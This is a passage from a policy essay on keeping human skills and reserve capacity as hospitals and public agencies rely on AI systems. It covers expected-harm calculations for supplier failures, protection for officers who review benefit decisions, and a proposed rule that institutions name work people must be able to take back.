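| Reading urgent scans, tested second supplier | 2% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Reviewing insurance paperwork | 2% | 60 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 50,000 |

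Only the hospital without a second supplier should pay for a reserve. But if half of all failures also stopped the second supplier, the expected harm in the middle row would rise to 610,000, and the hospital in that row should pay for a reserve too. Shared causes of failure therefore deserve as much attention as the importance of the task.

The formula leaves out failures that nobody notices. If no later evidence would expose a wrong decision, as with many benefit claims, people's ability to judge such decisions deserves protection even if the system never stops working. The officers who keep that ability also need the power to reverse decisions, or their practice will do little to help claimants.

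A government should also give priority to skills that would help to rebuild others, for instance by having humans continue to practise either radiology or pathology. Teachers deserve protection for the same reason. Preserving a skill in a few hospitals may be enough. If one colonoscopy in ten took place in a hospital with the 20% rule, the rule would cause about 16 missed cases per 10,000 procedures across the country, instead of 160. All of these missed cases would be among those hospitals' patients, so they would have a particularly good claim to a second reading by AI.

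Legislators could leave it to each institution to list the skills. DORA already requires financial firms to assess which of their technology contracts support critical or important functions. A similar law could require each hospital and public agency to name the work that people must be able to take back, state how quickly they must be able to do so, and show that they can in a test on a date the regulator chooses.
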